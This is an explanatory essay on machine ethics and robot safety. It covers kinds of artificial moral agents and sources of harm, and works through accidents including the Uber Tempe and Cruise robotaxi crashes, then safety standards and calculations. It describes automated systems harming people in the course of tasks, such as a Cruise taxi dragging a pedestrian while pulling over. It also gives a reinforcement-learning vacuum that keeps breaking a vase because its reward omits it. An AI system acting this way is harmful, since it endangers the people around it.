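# Moral machines: can engineers build artificial agents that minimise harm from malfunction and unintended consequences?

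## What does it mean for a machine to minimise harm?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose own decisions take account of right, wrong and harm. It draws on computer science, engineering and moral philosophy, and deals with robots and programs that act without a person approving each step, such as driverless trains, warehouse robots and share-trading software. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) credits Mitchell Waldrop with first using the name, in a 1987 magazine article. A symposium in 2005 brought researchers together under that name. These researchers call the machine they hope to build an artificial moral agent, meaning one that acts as a moral agent would, whether or not it has a mind.

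*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), an early argument for building machines that minimise harm, compares a machine that harms someone in ignorance with a toaster that catches fire. Nobody blames the toaster, though its designers may be at fault, and the machine may be just as blameless. The paper argues that blamelessness does too little to protect people once machines become complex, and that a system meant to minimise harm "must be cognizant of possible harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly". "Cognizant" need not mean conscious here, but the machine needs some internal representation of what each available action may lead to, and that representation has to affect which action it takes.

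A toaster's designers can anticipate nearly everything it will encounter. A robot or a large program is harder to predict because hundreds of engineers contribute to it, often at different companies, with each team building its own component. Allen and colleagues observe that no single person or group may fully grasp how the assembled system will respond to new inputs. If designers cannot foresee a situation, they cannot program the right response in advance, so the machine needs some way to work out a response when the situation arises.

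This follows only if the machine will act alone in unpredictable places. Engineers can also restrict where it operates or keep a person in charge, and Allen and colleagues accept this, saying they would turn back towards human intervention if artificial moral agents proved too hard to build or manage. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further and argue that the real subject is safety rather than moral agency. The proposal has another limit, since a machine's forecasts of harm also come from its designers or from data they chose. If engineers treat ethics as a set of constraints on a program, Allen and colleagues expect a "bounded morality" that is inoffensive only in situations the designers predicted.

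### Agents, hazards and risk

In engineering, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them towards some goal. A trading agent, for example, is software that decides on or places market orders without a person approving each one. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe autonomy as "independence from direct human oversight" (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Autonomy comes in degrees. A lift runs all day with no operator, but it can do little except go up and down a shaft. A robot that learns as it works has far more latitude, and its designers have correspondingly less control, as the roboticist Matthias Scheutz points out in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*.

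A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the scalding water in a coffeemaker. Its risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible injury and add up the results:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

where p is the probability of an injury and s a score for its severity. Suppose engineers score a minor scald at 1 and a burn that needs hospital treatment at 100. A fault that causes one minor scald in every 1,000 cups then carries the same risk as a fault that causes one hospital burn in every 100,000. The arithmetic hides a judgement, since somebody chose the 100, and many people would refuse to treat the two faults as interchangeable.

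To minimise harm, on this reading, is to keep total harm as low as possible while the machine still does its job. A coffeemaker with no power can't scald anyone, but it can't make coffee either. Doing nothing can also cause harm. Scheutz imagines a care robot whose patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot is obliged to consult a remote supervisor first, but the connection is down, so it must either break the rule or leave the patient in pain. Because no option eliminates the harm while meeting every obligation, the aim is to minimise harm rather than prevent it entirely.

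### Four ways to do harm

The most familiar source of harm is a malfunction, in which a faulty part or program makes a machine do something other than what its design calls for. For example, a worn wire can short-circuit a toaster and set it on fire. Software can malfunction even when it follows its code exactly. Programmers once saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so from 2000 onwards their software treated new dates as older than those of the 1990s. This was a malfunction because the software's design called for it to compare dates correctly.

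A machine can also do harm because its goal leaves something out. Allen and colleagues note that a search engine, while finding what the user wants, might collect data that the law treats as private, without the user's knowledge. This could happen even if every part worked properly, because the goal did not include privacy.

A correct program can also cause harm in a situation nobody foresaw. Scheutz gives the hypothetical but plausible example of a cat that jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum starts up, and the cat leaps off in fright and sprains its ankle. In practice, this case differs from the search engine because designers could not reasonably have listed everything that might land on a vacuum cleaner, whereas the search engine's designers could have thought of privacy. The distinction is not sharp, since one could say that the vacuum's goal also left something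 out, namely the comfort of cats.

Finally, several correct programs can do damage together. If a heater and an air conditioner in the same room have separate thermostats, with the heater set to 23 degrees and the air conditioner to 20, both work correctly but run against each other, wasting energy. Wallach and Allen give a much larger example, the American power blackout of 2003. In a passage quoted by their reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they describe how control systems at power plants began shutdown procedures and left almost no time for people to intervene. The blackout shows how fast linked systems can act, but it may not be a case of correct programs doing damage together, because it is unclear from the quoted passage whether every program involved worked correctly.

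The search engine, the vacuum cleaner and the two thermostats all produce unintended consequences, which are harms that occur when a machine works as designed but the design left something out. A test that compares a machine with its specification can catch the worn wire, but these four machines would pass it.

### Kinds of ethical agent and levels of morality

Two classifications help to answer how much of the work of avoiding harm the machine itself should do. The philosopher James Moor published the better known one in 2006 and gives it again in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

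An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are a device that warns pilots when the ground is near and a cash machine that limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent, typically a normal adult human, does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something).

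Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents, because he thinks full agency is too ambitious, at least for now, and implicit agency is inadequate. Scheutz supports the point about implicit agency by noting that the vacuum cleaner's built-in precautions fail in contexts its designers did not consider. However, Moor (2007) concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

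Wallach and Allen classify machines by their degree of autonomy and their degree of ethical sensitivity, meaning how far they can detect and use morally relevant facts. A hammer has neither. An aircraft autopilot has considerable autonomy but little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, is ethically sensitive but has little autonomy.

As both increase, a machine passes through three levels. At the first, operational morality, the moral significance of what the machine does lies entirely with the people who design and use it. They can anticipate the situations it will meet and program a response to each, as with a care robot whose patient may refuse to take a medicine. The second, functional morality, is a machine's ability to assess and respond to the ethical aspects of its options, short of full moral agency. Wallach and Allen think this becomes necessary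 when designers can no longer predict what the machine will face, and the 2006 argument depends on the same loss of predictability. The third level is full moral agency, which only people have so far.

A household thermostat has a little autonomy, since it turns on the furnace unprompted. It is sensitive to temperature, which is not an ethical consideration until someone connects it with a person's welfare. The thermostat is therefore an ethical impact agent with operational morality. If the manufacturer adds a minimum setting so that an elderly occupant cannot freeze, it becomes an implicit ethical agent.

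A factory robot that repeats one weld, and stops when a worker opens the gate of its enclosure, is an implicit ethical agent from the start. Its gate switch responds to one morally relevant fact, that a person is within reach, and its response is always the same. The robot's morality is operational, and its autonomy is low because it chooses little.

A trading agent has a lot of autonomy but almost no ethical sensitivity. It may set the price, size and timing of thousands of orders with no one watching each one. A cap on order size makes it an implicit ethical agent, much like the cash machine with its daily limit, but it has no mechanism for weighing how a trade may affect other people. The toaster argument is strongest for machines like this. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach expected present-day harm to groups of people to come chiefly from computer systems that control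 power grids, financial networks or lethal weapons.

Under some accounts of the scheme, the trading agent would have functional morality simply because it is autonomous, as the autopilot does. That uses the term too loosely, because neither machine assesses anything ethical. An article in the student magazine Yale Scientific, written with Wallach's help, uses the term more strictly and describes even the most advanced machines of its day as having only operational morality.

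### Learning from reward

Programmers write out a thermostat's rule in full, but other machines learn their rules. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward, a number that the designers attach to outcomes. At each step the program receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets back a reward and a new situation. In one standard version it keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed figure, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets 1 point for each patch of dirt, and its estimate for driving straight ahead from the doorway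 starts at 0. It drives ahead, gets 1 point, and reaches a spot where its highest estimate is 2. With a discount of 0.9, the new figure is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so a program that moves halfway each time raises its estimate to 1.4. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it tries another at random in case that one is better.

Nothing in this procedure refers to the vase beside the door. If the quickest route to the dirt knocks the vase over, and breaking it loses the vacuum no points, the estimates for that route stay high and the vacuum keeps taking it. The breakage is a side effect, a change that an agent makes to its surroundings and that its task did not require. It happens because the goal, expressed here as points, leaves out the vase. Wallach describes one approach to machine ethics in which a robot is rewarded for morally praiseworthy behaviour,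 but somebody still has to decide how much reward that behaviour earns.

### Why the question does not wait for a theory of mind

*Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) sets out two opposing philosophical positions on what a moral agent is. On the standard concept, a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness (experiences of its own). The functionalist concept, which comes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, allows for a "mind-less morality". In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) argues, in reply to Moor, that the weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all.

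Someone who agrees with Wandmacher can still want the warehouse robot to stop in time. The injury is the same on either view, and so is the engineer's task, which is to make the machine's choices depend on the harm they are likely to do. Allen and colleagues disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but agreed that they could study acceptable behaviour regardless. The same separation appears in recent work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) says that moral agents built on these models should show "functional autonomy", a practical ability to handle moral tasks without constant oversight, but does not claim that they have free will.

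Moor supports the separation with the example of a chess program, which has no consciousness but plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. The analogy removes the supposed need for awareness, but leaves the harder problem of saying what counts as a good decision. Chess has an agreed definition of winning, whereas moral behaviour, as Allen and colleagues admit, has no clear task specification.

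We can similarly set aside the question of responsibility for now. Moor suggests that people hold a robot causally responsible, meaning that its action brought about the harm, and then repair or reprogram it. Whether anyone should pay or face punishment is a question about the people who built, sold and used it.

Consciousness could still matter to an engineer in one way. Allen and colleagues leave open the possibility that emotions or consciousness are essential to good moral judgement and hard or impossible to simulate. If so, there will be a limit to how good machines' moral judgement can get. But that limit would show up in bad decisions, such as a care robot repeatedly misreading distress, and engineers could find it by testing the robot without first agreeing on what consciousness is.

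## How have robots hurt people?

A robot first killed a person in January 1979, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. The victim was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, where the company Litton had supplied an automated store for parts. One-ton transfer vehicles moved through the store's levels and fetched parts from the shelves. Judge Sullivan (1987), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, wrote that Williams had entered the third level to investigate a malfunction when one of the vehicles struck him from behind and crushed him. Maya Posch's account (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, differs slightly in that Williams went to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system had a fault. She adds that half an hour passed before anyone found his body.

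In court, Williams's family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn of its approach. Litton said that it had supplied a lockout, a control that keeps machinery from moving while people are inside. It alleged that Ford had let Williams in with the lockout off and without the training that Litton provided. A jury found Litton negligent. Michigan's courts later rejected Litton's claim against Ford on legal grounds, without deciding whether the lockout was off. Nothing in the judges' accounts suggests that the vehicle could detect a person in its path, so if the lockout was off, Williams's protection depended on somebody remembering to use it.

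### Inside the fence

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robotic arm. In Posch's account, a fence surrounded the arm, and unhooking the fence cut the power. Urada climbed over the fence without unhooking it, so the power stayed on. He then accidentally activated the arm, which was in manual mode, and it crushed him. His colleagues didn't know the controls, or that opening the fence would stop the arm, and they couldn't help him until someone managed to switch it off. Posch draws on press reports, so the finer details are less certain than those in the Williams case. If they are right, the fence worked as its designers intended, but it cut the power only when unhooked, even if someone was inside.

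A die-casting operator in the United States died in a similar way in 1984. According to Posch, the operator crossed the safety rail around a robot to clear scrap metal from the floor, bypassing the gate, which had an interlock (a switch that stops the machine when the gate opens). The CDC, the US public health agency, reported that the robot pinned him between its back end and a steel pole four inches thick. The pole was a safeguard meant to restrict unwanted movements of the arm. The robot then stalled but kept pressing on his chest. His heart and breathing stopped, and he died five days later. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks before the accident, and Posch thinks he believed the back end of the robot was safe.

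Wanda Holbrook died later, also at a Michigan plant, when a robot struck her in the head while she was inspecting machinery that wasn't working properly. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* describes her widower's lawsuit, which alleges that the robot should not have been able to reach the place where she was. If the allegation is correct, her death differs from the earlier one because the robot entered her area.

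All four of these people were dealing with a fault or clearing up, not running normal production, and three of them had gone into the space where the robot moved. Four well-publicised deaths are not a representative sample, but Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in a wider study of workplace accidents with industrial robots in Japan. The most common cause was people entering a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. A fence protects people only while they stay outside it, and they may have to go inside to fix a broken robot.

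### The Uber test car

An automated car on a public road can't be fenced off from people, so it has to detect them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to do this and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

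The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The system then tracked her until the collision but kept changing how it classified her.

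| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
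| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

These changes mattered because the system discarded an object's previous positions whenever its class changed. It predicted movement by combining those positions with a likely goal for that class of object. For example, a vehicle in a lane would probably carry on along that lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system recorded her as a series of new objects that either stood still or travelled parallel to the car. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

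At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than a set limit. The design then called for "action suppression", in which the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

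A rough calculation shows how much the pause cost. At 43 mph the car was covering about 19 metres a second, and it had about 22 metres left. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, this comes to

19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

even if the brakes reach full force at once. Within its limits, then, the system could no longer have stopped in time, though it could still have made the impact slower. The design excluded that as well. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision altogether, the system would only sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

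This left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked back at the road about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the recordings. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency, so Uber could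 have predicted that operators would sometimes fail as a safeguard.

The car had another safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians but was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking active, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, since Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors. Even so, 10 mph is far slower than the 39 mph at which Uber's car hit her.

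Uber's earlier record gave little warning of the crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle ran into the test car in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian. The fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so its claim is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar one.

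### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, unlike the Tempe car, which had someone on board who could have braked. It relied on remote staff in Arizona to help when a car got into difficulty. On 2 October 2023 one of these taxis hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

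Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together what happened from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Parts of the Exponent report are blacked out, and Koopman warns that both reports probably present Cruise as favourably as possible. The facts that count against the company are therefore fairly reliable.

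The woman was crossing against the signal. She walked across the taxi's lane and into the next one, where she stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi sped up by about 8 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A human driver in a Nissan then hit her at about 22 mph. The paths that the taxi's software had predicted for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but the software had no step for checking whether two other road users might collide with each other.

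The impact threw her into the taxi's lane, about 21 feet in front of it. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if it had braked immediately. By then its software had mostly lost track of her and detected only that something was in the road. It sent a braking command about half a second later and hit her at almost 19 mph. The front left wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact.

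The taxi stopped with her underneath it, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's engineers had programmed it to pull over after some collisions to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock, because a car standing in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. But the taxi's collision detector had wrongly registered an impact on its side, and its software had no information that a person was underneath. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

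Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent blamed for the accident. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The car had data that could have corrected the first two errors. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. One of the front wheels also spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated the spinning as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car without identifying the cause. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, so a general check for abnormal motion did more to protect her than the software meant to recognise people.

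The remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have stayed where it was until they had looked at the scene, and he has no doubt that moving made her injuries much worse. Waiting would have done very little harm here. A rule to wait after every collision would leave more cars standing in traffic, but a delay of a minute or so is better than sometimes driving over a person. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the manoeuvre to keep traffic moving, after sharp public criticism of its taxis for blocking streets. Exponent itself accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

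### Humanoid robots in 2026

Stopping a humanoid robot can itself be dangerous. Cutting the power would have saved Urada, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, and some models now weigh almost 200 pounds. In an article that Mint carried in mid-2026, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

The same article reports two incidents that had spread widely online. A humanoid in China kicked a small child during a performance, and another danced out of control at a restaurant. The article doesn't explain what went wrong in either case. A robot that kicks a child could have a faulty joint, or it could be performing its routine as programmed with no way to detect that a child is too close, and these problems would need different repairs.

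Humanoid makers told a reporter that they knew of no one whom their robots had killed or seriously injured. This is weak evidence of safety, because the makers have an interest in saying so and few of their robots work near people yet. At one car-parts factory, humanoids made by Agility, an American company, work inside a Plexiglas cage, which protects workers much as a fence around a robotic arm does. The makers want humanoids to work beside people without such a barrier, in factories and eventually in homes.

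### Which source of harm dominates

In most of the accidents that investigators have explained, the machine did roughly what its designers had specified, but the specification didn't account for something, usually a person in a place where the designers did not expect one. Urada's robot moved when he activated it, and the 1984 robot had no provision for a man who came over the rail. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash. As it was designed to, it discarded Herzberg's previous positions, delayed braking and then slowed gently.

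It is hard to accept that nobody foresaw the situation in Tempe, though one could argue this about the others. The strip between the two carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling people not to cross. The city counted pedestrians on that stretch a few months later and recorded 66 in a day, although a nearby musical event may have raised the number.

The Cruise accident is more mixed. Some of the company's staff described the Nissan throwing the woman into the taxi's path as an "insane hypothetical", and arguably nobody foresaw it. But the dragging could have been foreseen, because anyone designing what a car should do after a collision could ask whether somebody might be underneath it. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, although the false reading of a side impact looks more like a malfunction. Koopman calls such cases functional insufficiencies,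 meaning that the system worked as built but was not good enough for the situation.

Malfunctions did more to bring people within reach of robots than to cause the movements that killed them. The Williams case may be an exception. Writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Justice Levin (1989) described the machine that struck Williams as "malfunctioning". Sullivan's earlier opinion mentions only a malfunction in the storage system that Williams had gone to investigate. If Sullivan's version is more exact, the vehicle may have been making an ordinary trip. According to Holbrook's widower, her case involved both a malfunctioning robot and a design that allowed it to reach her.

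None of these accidents clearly happened because programs that each worked correctly caused harm in combination. Volvo's and Uber's braking systems could have conflicted in that way, so the engineers switched Volvo's off, which removed the system that might have saved Herzberg.

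## How does safety engineering keep robots from hurting people?

Safety engineers try to anticipate accidents like these before the machine reaches a factory. Their method is older than robots, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*) requires it. A manufacturer has to define what the machine is for, list its hazards, estimate the risk from each, decide which risks need reducing, and reduce them. The manufacturer then repeats the process, because a change that removes one hazard can introduce another.

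### Finding and ranking the hazards

Suppose a company is designing an arm that lifts hot castings out of a press and puts them on a table. The hazards of normal operation are easy to list. The arm can strike or crush someone, the gripper can drop a casting, and the casting can burn someone. The engineers then have to consider the rest of the machine's life, from delivery to scrapping, including cleaning and repair, when most of the factory victims died.

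Two techniques help engineers to be thorough. In failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the machine part by part and work out how each could fail and what would follow. If an air hose bursts, for example, the gripper loses pressure and drops the casting. Fault tree analysis starts with an injury and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. For example, the arm can crush a worker only if the worker is within reach while the arm has power. If there is a fence with a gate switch, either the switch has failed or the worker came in some other way.

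Kenji Urada climbed over the fence instead. Manufacturers can't dismiss this as the worker's fault, because the regulation requires them to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that breaks the instructions but follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Both techniques still depend on their users to imagine what could go wrong, and a fault tree leaves out any event that nobody thought of.

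Engineers rarely have reliable injury figures for a machine that hasn't been built, so they often grade its risks instead of calculating them. In one common scheme, from the international standard ISO 13849-1, they decide whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether someone could get out of the way. If a robot arm could crush an operator who steps inside every shift to clear scrap, and it moves too fast to dodge, the hazard gets the worst rating on all three questions, and the protection against it must meet the highest of five grades of reliability. If the operator rarely goes in, the required grade drops by one.

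### Design it out, guard it, and warn last

The regulation also fixes the order in which manufacturers reduce risks. They must first remove the hazard through the design, or reduce it if they can't. They must then use guards and other protective devices against the risks that remain. Only then may they rely on telling users about any remaining risk and the training or protective equipment it requires.

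For the casting arm, the best measure might be a chute that carries scrap out of the enclosure, so that nobody has a reason to go in. A fence and a gate switch would protect people who go in anyway, and a sign would warn them. The order makes sense because each measure depends on more things going right than the one before. The chute removes most visits without anyone having to remember a rule. The gate switch protects people only if it works and they use the gate. The sign helps only if a tired worker reads and obeys it, and even recent training did not save the die-casting operator in 1984.

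Several of the detailed rules address hazards like those in these accidents. Opening a gate must stop the machine, and if a worker could reach the arm before it stops, the gate must stay locked until it does. Operators must be able to check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while somebody is there. Where neither is possible, a warning signal must give people time to leave before the machine starts. Guards must not create hazards of their own, as the steel pole did in 1984, and they must be hard to bypass. Posch notes that people bypass safeguards despite repeated drills, which supports this last requirement. She also observes that robots are so expensive that fencing adds little to the total cost.

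### How reliable a safeguard has to be

A fence is a passive barrier, but a gate switch must detect an open gate and cut the power. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions like this one, which must operate correctly to keep people safe. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. Each sets a range for how often a function may fail dangerously, which means failing in a way that removes the protection.

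| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or constant use | Chance of failure when needed, for a function needed at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

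Even these low rates add up across a fleet. A thousand robots that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulate 6 million hours. At the highest failure rate level 2 allows, the company should expect about six dangerous failures of the gate function a year. At the highest rate level 3 allows, it should expect about one every 20 months. A failure injures someone only if that person relies on the gate before anyone notices the fault, so injuries should be much rarer than failures. The top two grades in ISO 13849-1, performance levels d and e, cover the same hourly ranges as levels 2 and 3.

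Engineers usually reach the higher levels by duplicating parts. If each of two gate switches has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing unnoticed between inspections, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same period is about 1 in a million. But if 2 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both switches, such as damp or a blow from a forklift, that chance rises twentyfold, to about 1 in 50,000. Engineers therefore put much of their work into making the two channels different, with separate wiring or different types of switch.

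Hourly failure rates suit parts that wear out, but a programming error produces the same wrong output every time the same inputs occur. IEC 61508 deals with software mainly by prescribing how people write, review and test it, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. These methods should reduce errors, but following them does not show how many remain.

Engineers keep safety functions separate from the main controller. The software that plans an arm's movements may be very large and change every month. A separate safety controller may check only that the gate is shut and the arm is below its speed limit, and cut the power if either check fails. Engineers can examine such a small program far more thoroughly, and they don't have to re-examine it whenever someone improves the motion planning. The safety controller also keeps running if the main software crashes. Volvo's automatic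 braking could have served as a separate safety system in the Uber test car.

The drawback of separation is that a simple safety controller has little information about what is going on. It will stop the arm when a gate is open, even if the room is empty. An unnecessary stop in a factory usually interrupts production for only a few minutes, but a car that brakes violently because of a false alarm can injure someone.

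### Sharing space with a person

A fence can't separate a robot and a person who work on the same object. One alternative is to make contact harmless. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits force and pressure for different parts of the body, based largely on when contact starts to hurt. A robot may press steadily on someone's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14 kg object, or knock it briefly with up to 280 newtons. The steady limit for the face is only 65 newtons, and designers are supposed to prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can. A robot within these limits would be very unlikely to kill someone by pinning him, as the die-casting robot did.

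To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body as a spring. If F is the greatest permitted force, k the stiffness of that part of the body and m the effective mass of the collision, the highest safe speed is

v = F ÷ √(m × k)

The effective mass m combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part, as 1/m = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(person). For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm with 10 kg of moving mass gives m = 8 kg, so v = 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres a second. With 40 kg of moving mass, the limit falls to about 0.40 metres a second. This is why robots that rely on gentle contact tend to be light and slow. The calculation also assumes a blunt surface. A screwdriver in the gripper concentrates the same force on a small area, so designers have to check the pressure as well.

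Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact altogether. Sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The distance it needs has four parts: how far the person walks before the robot is at rest, how far the robot travels before it reacts, how far it travels while braking, and a margin for errors in measurement. In a simplified form,

S = v(person) × (t(react) + t(stop)) + v(robot) × t(react) + ½ × v(robot) × t(stop) + margin

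The half appears because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its original speed. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, a standard figure for walking, and the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop, and the margin is 0.2 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it reacts and 0.15 while it brakes. Then

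S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres

More than half of the 1.09 metres is the distance the person walks, so shortening the robot's reaction and stopping times often helps more than slowing it a little. Halving the robot's speed also shortens its stopping time, to 0.15 seconds if it brakes equally hard, and reduces the distance needed to 0.69 metres. A robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches by gradually slowing down. The weak point is the assumed walking speed. If the person runs at 3 metres a second, the robot in the first example needs 1.65 metres, and a stop that begins at 1.09 metres comes too late.

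The formula also assumes that the sensors detect the person. A typical factory safety scanner avoids the trouble Uber's car had classifying Elaine Herzberg, because it does not classify anything. It treats whatever enters the zone as a person, so a stray trolley also stops the robot. Unnecessary stops are less of a problem in a factory than in traffic.

In February 2026 Mantis Robotics (2026) announced what it called the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with a safety certificate, which was issued by an outside testing firm, SGS Fimko. The arm senses nearby objects and adjusts its speed, and its safety functions meet performance level d. Its top speed is 10 metres a second and its reach is 0.9 metres. With the 0.1-second reaction time in the example, an arm at full speed could cross its whole reach before it began to brake, so it must slow down well before anyone is close. A certificate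 of this kind covers the arm, but whoever installs the arm still has to assess the tool it holds and the place where it works.

### Standards and the law

The main standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, divides the work in the same way. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build robots into production lines. ISO revised both parts in 2025. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American standards body, lists clearer functional safety requirements, new cybersecurity requirements, and a division of robots into two classes. The revision also incorporated the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The automation company IDEC notes that the standard now refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots". This change is sensible because the danger an arm poses can depend on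 its task, such as whether it is handing over a knife or a sponge.

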